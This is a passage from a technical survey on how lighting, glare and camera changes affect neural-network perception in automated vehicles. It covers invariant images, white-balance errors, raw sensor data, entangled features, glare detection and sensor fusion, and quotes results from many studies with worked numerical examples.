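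The CamVid comparison by Alshammari and colleagues ran into several of these problems. They used α = 0.48 and attributed it to the Bumblebee2, but the 2014 table gives 0.398 for that camera. If 0.398 is right, using 0.48 leaves a shift of about 0.06 between 5,000 K and 10,000 K, a fifth of the uncorrected change. They also applied the formula to CamVid's video without naming the camera that recorded it or deriving an α for it, so neither value is necessarily right for that video. The video was also compressed, and a processor had already applied its own white balance and tone curve.

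The wrong α probably wasn't the main reason invariant images scored below colour images in that study. The training and test images were converted with the same α, so the network could adapt to a constant error. Krajník's formula, which estimates its projection angle from the images by minimising entropy, did only slightly better than Maddern's.

A network can also have assumptions about the camera built into it. The colour-invariant layer in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* calculates its brightness and colour signals with the same 3×3 matrix for every camera. Brightness, for example, is 0.06 R + 0.63 G + 0.27 B. The variant that worked best at night is insensitive to the intensity of the light but not to its colour, so its output changes on a camera with a different white balance.

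Formulas that compare the logarithms of neighbouring pixels within each channel are easier to move to another camera, because a gain applied to the whole channel cancels. But their filter widths are set in pixels, so a new sensor with twice the resolution behind a similar lens needs a filter twice as wide to cover the same part of the road.

### White-balance errors in trained networks

A network trained on finished pictures has learned from colours that the cameras' white balance had already adjusted. Afifi and Brown point out that photographers tend to discard pictures with a strong colour cast, which is why large internet collections contain few of them.

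Six standard classifiers lost 10 to 11 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet pictures altered to look as if the camera had used one of five colour temperature settings between 2,850 K and 7,500 K, in two processing styles. Two segmentation networks, tested on a collection of general scenes, lost only 0.02 to 0.03 in IoU.

Multiplying the channels of a finished picture does not imitate such an error well, because the processor applies its non-linear steps after white balance. Afifi and Brown therefore started from 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and ten versions of each, rendered with other settings. For a new picture, their software finds the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and combines the colour changes measured on them. Each change is a formula with nine terms, including products such as R × G, whereas simple white balance uses one gain per channel.

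They used the same method to make extra training pictures. Testing on pictures made this way would overstate how well the method works, so they also rendered 518 raw photographs with software that closely reproduces a camera's processing. This gave 15,098 test pictures of ten kinds of object. The table shows the percentage that AlexNet, an early image classifier, got right.

| Training pictures | Automatic white balance | Various white-balance settings |
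|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| Plus random hue, saturation and brightness | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| Plus random shifts of each channel | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| Plus simulated white-balance errors | 79.9 | 78.8 |

The realistic errors helped most, but ordinary random colour changes gave most of that improvement. Correcting the test pictures without retraining the network gave 77.2. The tests used everyday photographs with a colour cast over the whole picture, so they don't cover shadow or glare.

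### Testing a network on an unfamiliar camera

Cameras differ in more than colour. *Neural Network Generalization* (2019) used ray-traced scenes to train a car detector on images from one simulated camera and test it on images from others. Pixel size affected how well the detector transferred. So did demosaicking, the step that fills in the two missing colours at each pixel, though its effect was large for 8-bit images but not for 10-bit ones.

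Fewer tests use two real cameras. *UniISP* (2026) replaces the camera's processing with a learned version that produces images for both people and neural networks. The researchers trained it on low-light outdoor images from a Sony camera and tested it on low-light outdoor images from a Nikon. It reached an mAP of 32.1 without retraining, which was 2.1 points below a baseline that used raw images. The version trained on Nikon images scored highest, so changing cameras probably lowered mAP by more than 2.1 points.

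Cui and colleagues tested changes of camera and changes of light in the same benchmark. They trained a detector on raw photographs from a Nikon camera and a segmentation network on raw photographs from an iPhone XS Max, all taken in fairly normal conditions. They then used a translation network to give the test images the colours of an iPhone X or a Samsung Galaxy S9. For the lighting tests, they darkened or brightened the images or added lens flare. The table gives the scores of networks that received the raw images directly, with and without augmentation during training.

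| Test images | Detection, mAP | Detection with augmentation | Segmentation, mIoU | Segmentation with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original camera, normal light | 87.7 | 87.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| iPhone X colours | 87.2 | 86.9 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| Samsung colours | 87.5 | 86.8 | 48.8 | 54.7 |
| Low light | 74.9 | 81.2 | 29.7 | 48.1 |
| Overexposure | 80.5 | 82.1 | 54.9 | 55.9 |
| Lens flare | 44.4 | 50.5 | 22.0 | 31.1 |

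New colours hardly affected detection, which covered only three classes of object. Segmentation lost almost 9 points with the Samsung's colours, perhaps because colour helps more with recognising materials such as grass and pavement than with finding the outline of a car.

The augmentation randomly changes the brightness, multiplies the colour channels by slightly different gains, or adds noise and blur. It recovered 6 of those 9 points but lowered the score on the original camera by about 1 point. It was much less effective against flare, which did far more damage than new colours. A detector trained on images with the same kind of flare scored 84.0, so the flare hadn't hidden most of the objects, and the original detector missed them because it had never learned to find them in flare.

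These camera results are somewhat optimistic because the translated images have the new camera's colours but keep the old one's lens effects, resolution and much of its noise. A real replacement would change all of these together, and its lens might produce more glare.

### Training on unprocessed sensor data

The image signal processor makes cameras more alike by converting their different colours to a common standard. Training on raw images avoids the many problems the processor causes, and the need to guess what it did, but loses this benefit. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, argue that raw images of the same scene differ much more between cameras than processed images do. When they changed the colour temperature, exposure or bit depth of raw test images, detection accuracy dropped sharply as the images moved further from the training conditions.

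Raw images also tend to lower accuracy with a single camera. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *ILLRAW*: most detectors were designed for finished pictures, and they start from weights trained on such pictures. Raw values also crowd into a narrow part of the range, especially in the dark, because no tone curve has spread them out.

RAWild tested a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on 24-bit driving images taken by day and night. The detector scored an mAP of 30.4 on linear raw images and 41.8 on finished pictures. Adding the RAWild adapter to the raw input raised the score to 55.4, so the raw images did contain useful information that the detector could not fully use on its own. The adapter is a small network that uses the distribution of pixel values in each image to set two corrections. These are a smooth tone curve for each channel and a grid of 3×3 colour matrices,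 which lets the colour correction vary with position and brightness.

ILLRAW replaces only the detector's first layer. The new layer estimates which areas are bright and which are dark, and processes the raw green data separately from the red and blue. Green is usually the strongest channel, so it preserves more detail in dark areas, while red and blue can still show an object's edge where green is close to saturation. The balance between the channels depends on the sensor's filters and on the light, so the new layer might need retraining for another camera.

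Liu and colleagues also trained one detector on a mixture of images from several devices. On a collection from four cameras and phones, their adapter scored 35.3, compared with 25.4 for linear raw images and 26.0 for the best earlier method. When the test required the rectangles to fit the objects more closely, the adapter led linear raw images by only about 1 point (13.4 against 12.3).

The mixture doesn't show what happens with an unfamiliar camera, because training included images from most of the devices used in the test. One phone, the OnePlus 5T, appears only in the test images. A separate score for it would have been very informative, but the paper gives only the combined result.

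The same work describes how to simulate new sensors. The software starts from the measured colour responses of 28 cameras and generates plausible new responses between them. It then calculates the 3×3 matrix that best converts an average camera's colours to the new camera's, using the 24 patches of a colour chart under light between 2,500 K and 20,000 K. Finally, it varies exposure, black level, saturation and bit depth. These changes don't move objects within the image, so the labels stay valid.

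Training on simulated sensors could be a cheap way to prepare a network for cameras that a team doesn't yet own. However, Liu and colleagues report scores on the simulated sensors, so their results don't establish that the training helps on an unseen real one. The simulation also works pixel by pixel, so it can't imitate the glare of a different lens or restore clipped detail.

### What to do when the camera changes

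The first step is to calibrate the new camera in its final position behind the windscreen. The team measures the sensor's output in complete darkness and the level at which each channel saturates, and checks whether doubling the exposure doubles the pixel value. The team can also photograph a black patch next to a bright lamp to see how much glare the lens and windscreen add. Any reading above the dark level, apart from the little light the patch reflects, comes from stray light.

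If the system uses the daylight formula, the team photographs a grey card under different kinds of daylight and calculates

α = change in log(G/R) / change in log(B/R)

One pair of photographs isn't enough, because the mixed light on sunlit ground skews the result. In the sun-and-shade example used throughout, one pair gives 0.46/1.08, or about 0.42, instead of the data sheet's 0.464. Readings from several times of day will give a better compromise. The team should also switch off automatic white balance and local tone mapping for this input, or have the camera save its gains with every frame.

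A 3×3 matrix converts the new camera's linear colours to those of the camera the network was trained on. The matrix is calculated from photographs of a colour chart taken with both cameras in the same light. This is worth trying before retraining because it leaves the network unchanged.

Next, the team records paired scenes, with the old and new cameras side by side and triggered together. Existing data sets are unlikely to provide these. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) found no data set, real or simulated, with simultaneous recordings from two types of vehicle, and so generated one in the CARLA simulator. The number of cameras and their internal geometry stayed the same, so this approach can guide tests of a new mounting position but not of a new colour response. The road drives should cover the same lighting conditions as the original tests, with automatic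 exposure switched on in both cameras.

The team then runs the unchanged network on both recordings and compares the results for each condition. Suppose the network detects 95% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 85% against a low sun with the old camera, but 94% and 70% with the new one. Changing the camera lowers the detection rate by 1 percentage point in ordinary light and 15 points in glare. If the team tested only in ordinary light, it would miss nearly all of the problem.

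Pairing also makes smaller differences detectable. If the network finds 40 pedestrians only with the old camera and 20 only with the new one, the difference is 20. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √60, or 8, so this one is probably real. This assumes that the 60 detections come from separate encounters, rather than from repeated frames of a few encounters.

The team's next step depends on which conditions show the loss. If it appears in every condition, the likely causes are colour, noise or resolution, and fine-tuning on labelled images from the new camera should help. The team should mix those images with old ones and include simulated white-balance errors in the training. If the loss appears only in glare, more images in ordinary light will do little, and the team should first check the lens, the glass and the exposure control. After any retraining, it has to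 repeat the tests in every condition, including those the system passed before.

An update to the image signal processor calls for the same comparison, even though the vehicle looks no different. The team can run the old and new software on the same raw recordings, so the pairing can be exact.

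## When lighting and scene content are mixed in the network's features

Paired tests show that a network loses accuracy when the light changes, but not why. The cause is often in the features, the internal numbers the network computes from the pixels. In feature entanglement, lighting and scene content affect the same features, so a change in one interferes with how the network interprets the other. If a feature is high for lane markings and also rises at the edge of any shadow, the network can't tell the two apart from that feature alone.

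### Why the two get mixed

A pixel value of 0.12 can come from a surface with a reflectance of 0.6 under light of 0.2, or from one with a reflectance of 0.2 under light of 0.6. *Texture-aware Intrinsic Image Decomposition with Model- and Learning-based Priors* (2025) points out that infinitely many such pairs produce the same image. The surroundings often, but not always, show which pair is correct. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, gives the example of a bright patch of road that could be white paint or a reflection.

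Lighting and objects are also correlated in the training data, which adds to the problem. Suppose 90% of the vehicles in a set of night images have their lamps on. A detector that responds only to lamps finds all of these, and the few unlit vehicles have little influence on its training. The detector has learned a lighting shortcut, meaning it uses a lighting effect as evidence for an object because the two usually appear together. It will miss an unlit car parked on a dark road.

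*How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) found what looks like such a shortcut in MonoDepth, a network that estimates distances from a single image. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog into road scenes from KITTI, the network's depth map showed flat road in their place. After they added a shadow beneath each object, the network detected both, although it cut the fridge off at the gap between its two doors. Nearly all the cars in KITTI have a dark shadow underneath, so a dark lower edge was a reliable sign of an obstacle during training. The network also detected a car almost completely after the researchers erased all of it except the bottom and side edges.

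This evidence comes from one network, one data set and a few edited pictures. MonoDepth may respond to any dark lower edge, whether or not it is a shadow. Either way, the cue depends on the light, because a low sun can shine under a tall lorry and brighten the road beneath it.

### Two opposite failures

The network may mistake lighting for scene content, such as a shadow edge for a kerb or lane line. The striped railing shadows in LanEvil++ caused such errors. The 2026 version of *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) studied stripes of sunlight inside a larger shadow. Three lane detectors with different designs labelled the stripes as lane markings. In some simulated scenarios, the vehicle left its correct path in 100% of runs.

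The researchers designed these stripes to cause errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary shadows cause them. Blurring or compressing the image gave little protection. Tracking lanes from frame to frame worked better and stopped the system from accepting 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lanes.

According to the paper, lane detectors mistake bright areas inside a shadow for lane markings because removing shadows beforehand tends to leave those areas unchanged. That is plausible, but a network could make the same mistake without shadow removal, since a narrow bright stripe on dark asphalt looks much like a painted line.

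The opposite failure occurs when an invariance step removes useful lighting information. A brake light or a traffic signal lamp has the same reflectance whether it is on or off. *SwinShadow* (2024) notes that shadows provide information about the direction of the light and the shape of hidden objects. With the sun 30 degrees up, a child 1.2 metres tall casts a shadow about 2.1 metres long. If she is standing between two parked vans, her shadow may be visible on the road before she is.

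Some recent methods therefore keep the lighting information and use it. *See through the Dark* (2025) predicts which parts of the space around a vehicle are occupied at night. It first estimates an illumination map. It uses the map to compensate for underexposure when it samples features from the image, and to limit the harm from overexposed areas around headlights and streetlamps when it projects those features into 3D. The raw-image detector ILLRAW, by Wang and colleagues, uses its estimate of bright and dark areas in a similar way. Both methods use only the strength of the light, so they don't address whether an edge comes from a shadow or from paint.

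### Splitting the image into reflectance and shading

Intrinsic image decomposition tries to separate lighting from scene content before detection. It splits each pixel value into reflectance times shading, where shading is the light that reaches the surface, including the effect of the surface's angle. If the split were perfect, the reflectance image would contain the lane markings and no shadows.

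Since many splits fit the same image, the software needs further assumptions. A common one, which goes back to Retinex, is that shading varies smoothly while reflectance changes abruptly. Woo's network, for example, is trained with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring shading values. In the shadow used throughout, the green light falls from 1.00 to 0.16 at the edge. If it falls in one step, the squared difference is 0.84², or 0.71. If the fall is spread evenly over ten steps, the squared differences total only 0.07. Assigning the edge to reflectance avoids the penalty altogether. The assumption therefore favours the wrong answer for a sharp shadow, and the training examples have to outweigh it.

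Multiplying reflectance by shading also can't describe a lamp, which produces its own light. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LightCity*, therefore use

image = reflectance × shading + residual

The residual contains glossy reflections, light passing through transparent surfaces, the background and light sources. A lit brake light is in the residual, so a detector given only the reflectance image could not recognise that the car ahead is braking.

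LightCity is a set of more than 50,000 rendered city images with over 300 skies. It shows the same view under several kinds of light and includes the correct reflectance. Two existing networks left street shadows in their reflectance images, and their predicted reflectance changed with the light.

Bao and colleagues then trained two other networks, DMP and DPF, first on indoor scenes alone and then on indoor scenes plus LightCity. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted reflectance in decibels. An increase of 10 dB means the average squared error is ten times smaller.

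| Network | Training images | City scenes | Garden scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMP | Indoor | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| DMP | Indoor and LightCity | 22.8 | 15.1 |
| DPF | Indoor | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| DPF | Indoor and LightCity | 18.9 | 13.1 |

DMP gained 5.2 dB on city scenes, cutting the squared error by more than two thirds. On the garden scenes, which came from another data set, it gained only 2.0 dB. Its score there, 15.1 dB, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost as large as the 0.20 difference between lane marking and asphalt in the earlier examples.

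Bao and colleagues attribute the improvement to training on the same views in different light. But the comparison networks had trained only on indoor scenes, so some of the gain may come from adding outdoor ones. A fairer comparison would train a network on the same number of city images with a single sky. The study also doesn't test whether a detector works better with the predicted reflectance.

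Tests of such networks can easily overstate how well they perform. Woo used an animated film with 23 scenes for which the correct reflectance is known. Some earlier studies had divided the film into training and test images frame by frame, so nearly identical frames ended up in both sets. For three networks, splitting by frame raised the reflectance score by 1.6 to 2.0 dB compared with splitting by scene, and by more than 10 dB after longer training. Driving video has the same problem because successive frames show almost the same street.

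Woo also trained a network to estimate how uncertain the split is at each pixel. Discarding the 75% of pixels with the highest uncertainty reduced the squared error on the rest by 77%. This is the error in the recombined image, not in the reflectance. If the network splits 0.12 into 0.2 × 0.6 when the truth is 0.6 × 0.2, the recombined value is still 0.12. The uncertainty estimate is trained on the same recombined image, so it can miss the confusion between paint and light that matters on a road.

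A second measurement could resolve part of the ambiguity. *VT-Intrinsic* (2025) combines an ordinary image with a thermal one. An opaque surface absorbs the light it doesn't reflect and warms up, so dark asphalt in the sun should be warmer than pale concrete in the shade, even if they look equally bright. On a road, however, tyres, engines and wind also change the temperature.

### Separate codes for light and content

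A network can store lighting and content in separate groups of features, instead of splitting the pixels. Researchers call this a disentangled representation. Ideally, moving the sun changes only the lighting features, and replacing a car with a bicycle changes only the content features.

A network can discover such codes from ordinary unlabeled images, as many researchers had hoped, only if the method and the data bring in further assumptions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018; final version 2019).

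A simple case shows why. Suppose content c and lighting l are two independent numbers, each following the same bell curve around zero. A second network could store these two codes instead:

u = (c + l)/√2  and  v = (c − l)/√2

The new codes are also independent and follow the same bell curve. They contain the same information, since c = (u + v)/√2, so the second network can reproduce every image equally well. If the light increases by 1 and the content stays the same, u rises by 0.71 and v falls by 0.71, so both codes mix light and content. It is impossible to tell from any collection of unlabelled, unpaired images which network has the right codes. The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors and to distributions other than the bell curve.

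Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven simple data sets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the codes separated. Adding the strength of the training penalty raised this to 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to random differences between training runs. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels, and no evidence that better separation reduced the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks.

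The theorem doesn't apply directly to a vehicle's detector, which is trained on labelled objects. But the label "car" doesn't indicate whether the bodywork or the dark patch beneath the car is better evidence. To learn that, the network needs examples where one appears without the other, or a built-in rule about how light behaves.

Such a rule can come from physics, but it may remove too much. The colour-invariant layer in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* has a variant, C, that is meant to ignore shadow edges and light intensity. It measures changes in the ratio between a colour signal and brightness. Like Maddern's formula, it can't distinguish shades of grey, so a white line on grey asphalt disappears along with the shadow.

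### What pairs of images can and can't teach

Paired images can help a network separate lighting from scene content because they show what stays the same when something else changes. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that a network can learn separate codes for different factors from pairs that share some of them. Training requires only the number of factors that changed, not which ones.

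Their practical method doesn't need the number. It encodes both images and measures how much each part of the code differs between them. It treats a part as shared if the difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences. For each shared part, it gives both images the average of their two values, then tries to rebuild each image. In experiments with over 15,000 models on five data sets, including real images of a robot arm, this separated the factors reliably.

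The proof assumes that the factors vary independently, but on roads they don't, because lamps are usually lit when it is dark. It also assumes that an image determines every factor. This is false when pixels saturate, because the same white patch may hide a pedestrian or an empty lane.

What the network learns to separate also depends on the kind of training pairs. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents a theory of when limited supervision guarantees separation. If every pair shows the same scene in different light, training can keep the content code steady, but the lighting code may still contain some content. That is usually harmless for a detector that uses only the content code. However, such a detector can't tell whether brake lights are on unless the designers treat them as content and keep them unchanged within each pair.

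The separate lighting code also solves a conflict that Dias Da Cruz and colleagues point out. A network that gives two differently lit images the same code can't rebuild both, because one code produces only one picture. They solved this by averaging out the lighting. A second code lets the network keep the lighting information and rebuild both images. Carlson and colleagues fed the known sun position into the second code, so their network didn't have to infer the lighting.

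When a new image gave a blurred picture, Dias Da Cruz and colleagues replaced the image's code with the most similar code from the training set, which gave a sharp picture of a different scene. This replacement may be acceptable for deciding whether a car seat is occupied, but it would be dangerous for locating a pedestrian.

The easiest pairs to make consist of an ordinary image and an artificially darkened copy. MAET, a detector described in *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026), trains on such pairs. Training on these pairs, like training with random brightness changes, can't teach a network to ignore a shadow edge.

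### Forcing the lighting information out

Adversarial training, described earlier as a way to align features, changes the features until a second network can no longer predict the lighting from them. The argument is that a detector can't use lighting as a shortcut if its features contain no information about it.

This can distort the features for pedestrians if they are rarer at night. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of day and night images, with a pedestrian in 30% of the day images and 10% of the night ones. An image with a pedestrian then has a 75% chance of being a day image, so even a feature that detects pedestrians perfectly also helps predict the lighting. Making pedestrians equally common by day and night removes this correlation, but a team would have to do the same for every class that matters.

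The second network may also fail because it is too small or badly trained, even if the features still contain lighting information. To check, the team should freeze the trained detector and train a new, stronger network to predict the lighting from its features. If the new network succeeds, the information is still there, and the detector only learned to encode it in a form the second network couldn't decode.

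### Finding out what a network relies on

A team can examine an existing network in three steps, starting by varying only the light and measuring how much the features change. A simulator is the easiest source of images for this, and Carlson and colleagues used one for their relighting work. *NPSim* (2025) aims to turn labelled daytime photographs into realistic night images without changing their content. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides real day and night pairs from a closed test field, aligned to within centimetres. Both cover only darkness, so tests with shadow or low sun still need a simulator or new recordings.

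The size of the movement means little by itself because each layer has its own scale. Suppose a shadow moves the features of an asphalt patch by 2.0 units, while asphalt and pavement in the same light are typically 2.5 units apart. The ratio is 0.8, so the shadow changes the features almost as much as a different surface would. The team should calculate this ratio for each pair and look at the distribution. The colour-invariant layer's evaluation compared average features over all normal and all dark images, which can hide changes. If a shadow raises a feature by 1 in half the images and lowers it by 1 in the rest, the average stays the same.

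The second step is to test whether the features reveal the sun's position. The team freezes the network and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the features whether the sun is ahead, behind, to the left or to the right. The sun's calculated bearing and the vehicle's heading give the correct answer for each image, so nobody has to label them by hand. If all four directions are equally common, guessing would be right 25% of the time. *DepthCues* (2024) similarly tests how well large pretrained vision models handle six cues to depth, one of which is light and shadow.

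A probe can predict the sun's position from the scene's content instead of its lighting. If the team always drove down one street at 8 a.m., features that identify the street would be enough to predict where the sun was. The test drives should therefore use different streets from the training drives, for the same reason that Woo kept whole scenes apart. The team can also train a second probe on the correct object labels alone. If it does equally well, the scene's content is enough to predict the sun's position.

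A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's features, can detect the lighting perfectly even if the network's decisions don't depend on it. Suppose the features of an asphalt patch are (0.8, 0.1) in the sun and (0.8, 0.9) in the shade, and the network labels a patch as road whenever the first number exceeds 0.5. A probe can tell sun from shade by the second number, but the network labels the patch as road in both cases. To test for dependence, the team can change only the second number from 0.1 to 0.9 and check whether the output changes. In a real network, the lighting information is usually spread over many features, and changing them all may produce a combination that no image would produce. A probe can also miss lighting information that later layers use, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the network is safe.

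The third step directly tests the network's decisions on objects in lighting that they rarely appeared in during training. The team looks for cases where the object and its usual clue occur separately, such as an unlit vehicle at night or a bright reflection with no vehicle near it. A simulator can also remove a single car's shadow. The table shows invented results for a car detector.

| Scene | Dark patch on the road | No dark patch |
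|---|---|---|
| Car present | detects 95% of cars | detects 70% of cars |
| No car present | reports a car in 12% of images | reports a car in 1% of images |

Removing the shadow lowers this detector's performance by 25 percentage points, and a dark patch alone makes it detect a nonexistent car in 11% more of the images, so it clearly relies on the patch. Training it on more images of cars without dark shadows, and of dark patches without cars, would address both errors.

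Edited photographs need an extra control because the network may react to traces of the editing. The team can make a similar edit to an empty part of the road and check that the detections stay the same.

If the lighting can be inferred from the features but the network's decisions don't change in any of these tests, there is little reason to remove the lighting information. Doing so could remove information about brake lights as well as shadows.

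## Detecting glare while driving and falling back safely

When glare completely hides a pedestrian from the camera, the vehicle can still avoid hitting her if it detects early enough that the camera can no longer see part of the road. Degradation detection does this by checking whether the camera image is still reliable enough to use and triggering a warning or a fallback when it isn't.

### From bright patches to trained networks

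A simple glare detector marks pixels near their maximum value, joins neighbouring ones into patches, and keeps the patches shaped like a light source. One common measure of roundness is 4π · area / perimeter², which is 1 for a circle and 0.50 for a rectangle four times as long as it is wide. A minimum of 0.7 would reject the side of a white lorry, but it would also reject real glare, such as streaks from a dirty windscreen or a sun half hidden by a building.

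In *Let The Sunshine in*, Yahiaoui, Uřičář and colleagues (2020) described most earlier detectors as variations on this approach and considered them too fragile for a safety function. For the wide-angle cameras around a car, they combined a detector based on classical image processing with a neural network that could learn from the whole scene. No public glare dataset existed, so they made their own.

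Esfahani and Wang (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, looked for a detector that would work on any camera. They collected 200 images from the internet, and a team marked the glare in each by hand. Besides the colour image, their network received a map that is high where a pixel is bright, colourless and in an area of low contrast:

glare map = brightness × (1 − colour saturation) × (1 − local contrast)

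A patch of glare with values of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.10 scores 0.81. A red brake light with the same brightness and contrast but a colour saturation of 0.90 scores only 0.09. But a sunlit white van might have values of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.10 and score 0.77, so the network has to distinguish it from glare in some other way.

With the colour image and this map, the network found 76% of the glare pixels, but only 45% of the pixels it marked were glare. Its accuracy was 87%, but these scores imply that glare covered roughly 11% of the pixels, so a detector that never reported glare would have been right for about 89% of them.

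Blinding glare is rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector makes one decision per second, glare blinds the camera in 1% of those seconds, and the detector catches 90% of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other seconds, there are about 71 false alarms an hour and 32 correct ones. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but at motorway speed the car would travel another 60 metres during the two extra seconds.

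The test data can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found imprecise labels and data leakage (information from the test images had reached the training set) in WoodScape's images of dirty lenses. Yahiaoui and colleagues planned to release their glare images through the same project. The finding concerns dirt, not glare, but a team should check for imprecise labels and leakage before trusting any published score for a degradation detector.

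### Predicting what the network will miss

Bright pixels are an unreliable sign that glare has impaired perception. The sun can saturate a large patch of sky without hiding anything the vehicle needs, while veiling glare can wash out a lane marking without saturating any pixels, so a brightness threshold misses it.

Ma, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving*, therefore estimate how much flare affects each detected object. An ordinary detector first proposes rectangles, each with a confidence a. A small network examines the pixels inside each rectangle and outputs a number m for the effect of flare. A second, even smaller network then replaces the original confidence with

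score = log [ p(a, m | real object) / p(a, m | no object) ]

Suppose that in a clear image, a confidence of 0.3 is twice as common among false detections as among real ones. The score is then log 0.5, or −0.69. Flare lowers the confidence for real objects, so under strong flare the same 0.3 might be twice as common among real detections as among false ones, which gives a score of +0.69. The system can then keep a low-confidence detection that it would otherwise have discarded.

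To train this method, Ma and colleagues added artificial flare to 10,000 driving images, making six versions of each. One network learned to score the effect of flare on each rectangle of an image by comparing the clean and altered versions. A second network learned to predict that score from the altered version alone, since a moving vehicle has no clean version to compare.

The improvement was small. Average precision rose from 0.643 to 0.653 for cars, from 0.440 to 0.452 for pedestrians and from 0.519 to 0.540 for traffic lights. The study also directly tested whether pixel differences are a good guide to lost detections. When the system could compare each rectangle with the clean version, the learned measure raised the score for cars to 0.659, while the average squared pixel difference raised it to only 0.648, a gain less than a third as large.

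Removing the flare from the image raised the score for cars more, from 0.641 to 0.680. Ma and colleagues consider this figure inflated because the removal network had been trained on much of the same artificial flare. The network also took 191 milliseconds per image, compared with 19 for their method, and sometimes erased traffic lights.

They also tried their method on 10,000 unaltered images, only a few of which contained natural flare. Average precision rose by 0.001 to 0.026 across four detectors. The largest gain is hard to attribute to flare when so few images contain any. Perhaps the extra network also corrects confidence errors unrelated to light.

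The method can't replace a warning system, because it estimates the effect of flare only where the detector has proposed a rectangle. If glare hides a car so completely that the detector proposes no rectangle there, the method makes no estimate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't recover such objects and recommend relying on lidar or radar for them.

A warning system could use the same kind of image pairs but estimate the detector's loss of confidence for every part of the road ahead. If the detector's confidence in a pedestrian falls from 0.90 in the clean image to 0.25 in the altered one, the training target for that area is a loss of 0.65. For a saturated patch of sky, the target is zero. The pairs should also include empty road with artificial pedestrians added at random, so that the network doesn't learn to predict a loss only where a pedestrian is still visible.

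The vehicle can also check its current detections against earlier ones and a stored map. If it has been following a car for ten seconds and the car disappears from the detections without first leaving the lane, the camera has probably failed to detect it. The vehicle can similarly check whether the camera detects the signs and buildings stored in the map.

### Giving radar and lidar more weight

Sensor fusion combines the measurements of several sensors into one description of the road. Glare in the camera doesn't directly affect radar or lidar, but the vehicle benefits from this only if the fusion software accounts for the camera being unreliable. The software normally treats the absence of a camera detection as evidence that the road is clear.

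Suppose a radar signal suggests a 50% chance that a pedestrian is ahead, but the camera detects nobody. In ordinary light, the camera misses 5% of pedestrians and correctly detects nobody on 99% of empty roads. This result therefore multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05, which lowers the chance from 50% to about 5%. The software would probably dismiss the radar signal.

If glare makes the camera miss 70% of pedestrians, the lack of a detection multiplies the odds that one is there by only 0.70/0.99, or 0.71, and the chance is still 41%, which is high enough to justify braking. The radar reading is the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on whether the software uses the miss rate for ordinary light or the one for glare.

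Other types of sensor can take over only some of the camera's tasks. Esfahani and Wang suggest giving more authority to lidar or to an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. An inertial sensor can help the vehicle track its position for a short time, but it can't detect a pedestrian. Neither radar nor lidar can read the colour of a traffic light, so a vehicle approaching a junction with the sun behind the lights needs a second camera with a different view, or has to slow down and prepare to stop.

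Tests of sensor fusion should degrade one sensor's data at a time, by a known amount. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) provides data for such tests by adding controlled faults to the camera, radar and lidar recordings of an existing driving dataset. The camera faults block part of the view but don't imitate glare, so a team can use them to check whether its software relies less on one sensor and more on another, but not whether it detects glare and responds that way.

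### Why a robot's success doesn't transfer to the road

In *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps*, Tsai (2026) weighted a small indoor robot's depth readings by their reliability, which raised the share of successful runs under severe glare from 28.6% to 91.4%.

The robot's depth camera projects an infrared pattern and calculates distances from two views of it. Shiny floors and glass distort the pattern, which creates false obstacles in the robot's map and makes it stop or take detours. A small network estimates the reliability R of each reading on a scale from 0 to 1. The software ignores readings below 0.3 and uses the others to update each cell of the map:

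new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × R × reading

Under severe glare, emergency stops fell from 6.84 to 0.85 per 10 metres. Much of the benefit came from ignoring the worst readings, which alone raised the success rate to 85.5%. Weighting without this step reached 65.2%. The baseline was also weak, since a simple filter that rejects sudden changes in depth achieved 68.5%.

The robot failed because glare made it detect obstacles that didn't exist, so discarding doubtful readings helped. Low sun mainly makes a car's camera miss real obstacles, which is the more dangerous error on the road, and discarding readings can't recover them.

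The update formula could even make the software miss a real obstacle. If every reading is 1 and R stays at 0.6, the cell's value settles at 0.6, but the software marks an obstacle only above 0.7. Tsai concedes that the method may miss obstacles when most of the view is unreliable, but the main scores cover false obstacles, free space and completed runs, and don't count missed obstacles separately.

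The robot also has far more time to react than a car does. Its map registers obstacles up to 5 metres away, a distance a car at 30 metres per second covers in 0.17 seconds. Tsai suggests that the robot slow down and look again from another angle when too much of the view is unreliable. Slowing down also makes sense for a car, if it detects the glare early enough.

### How early the vehicle has to react

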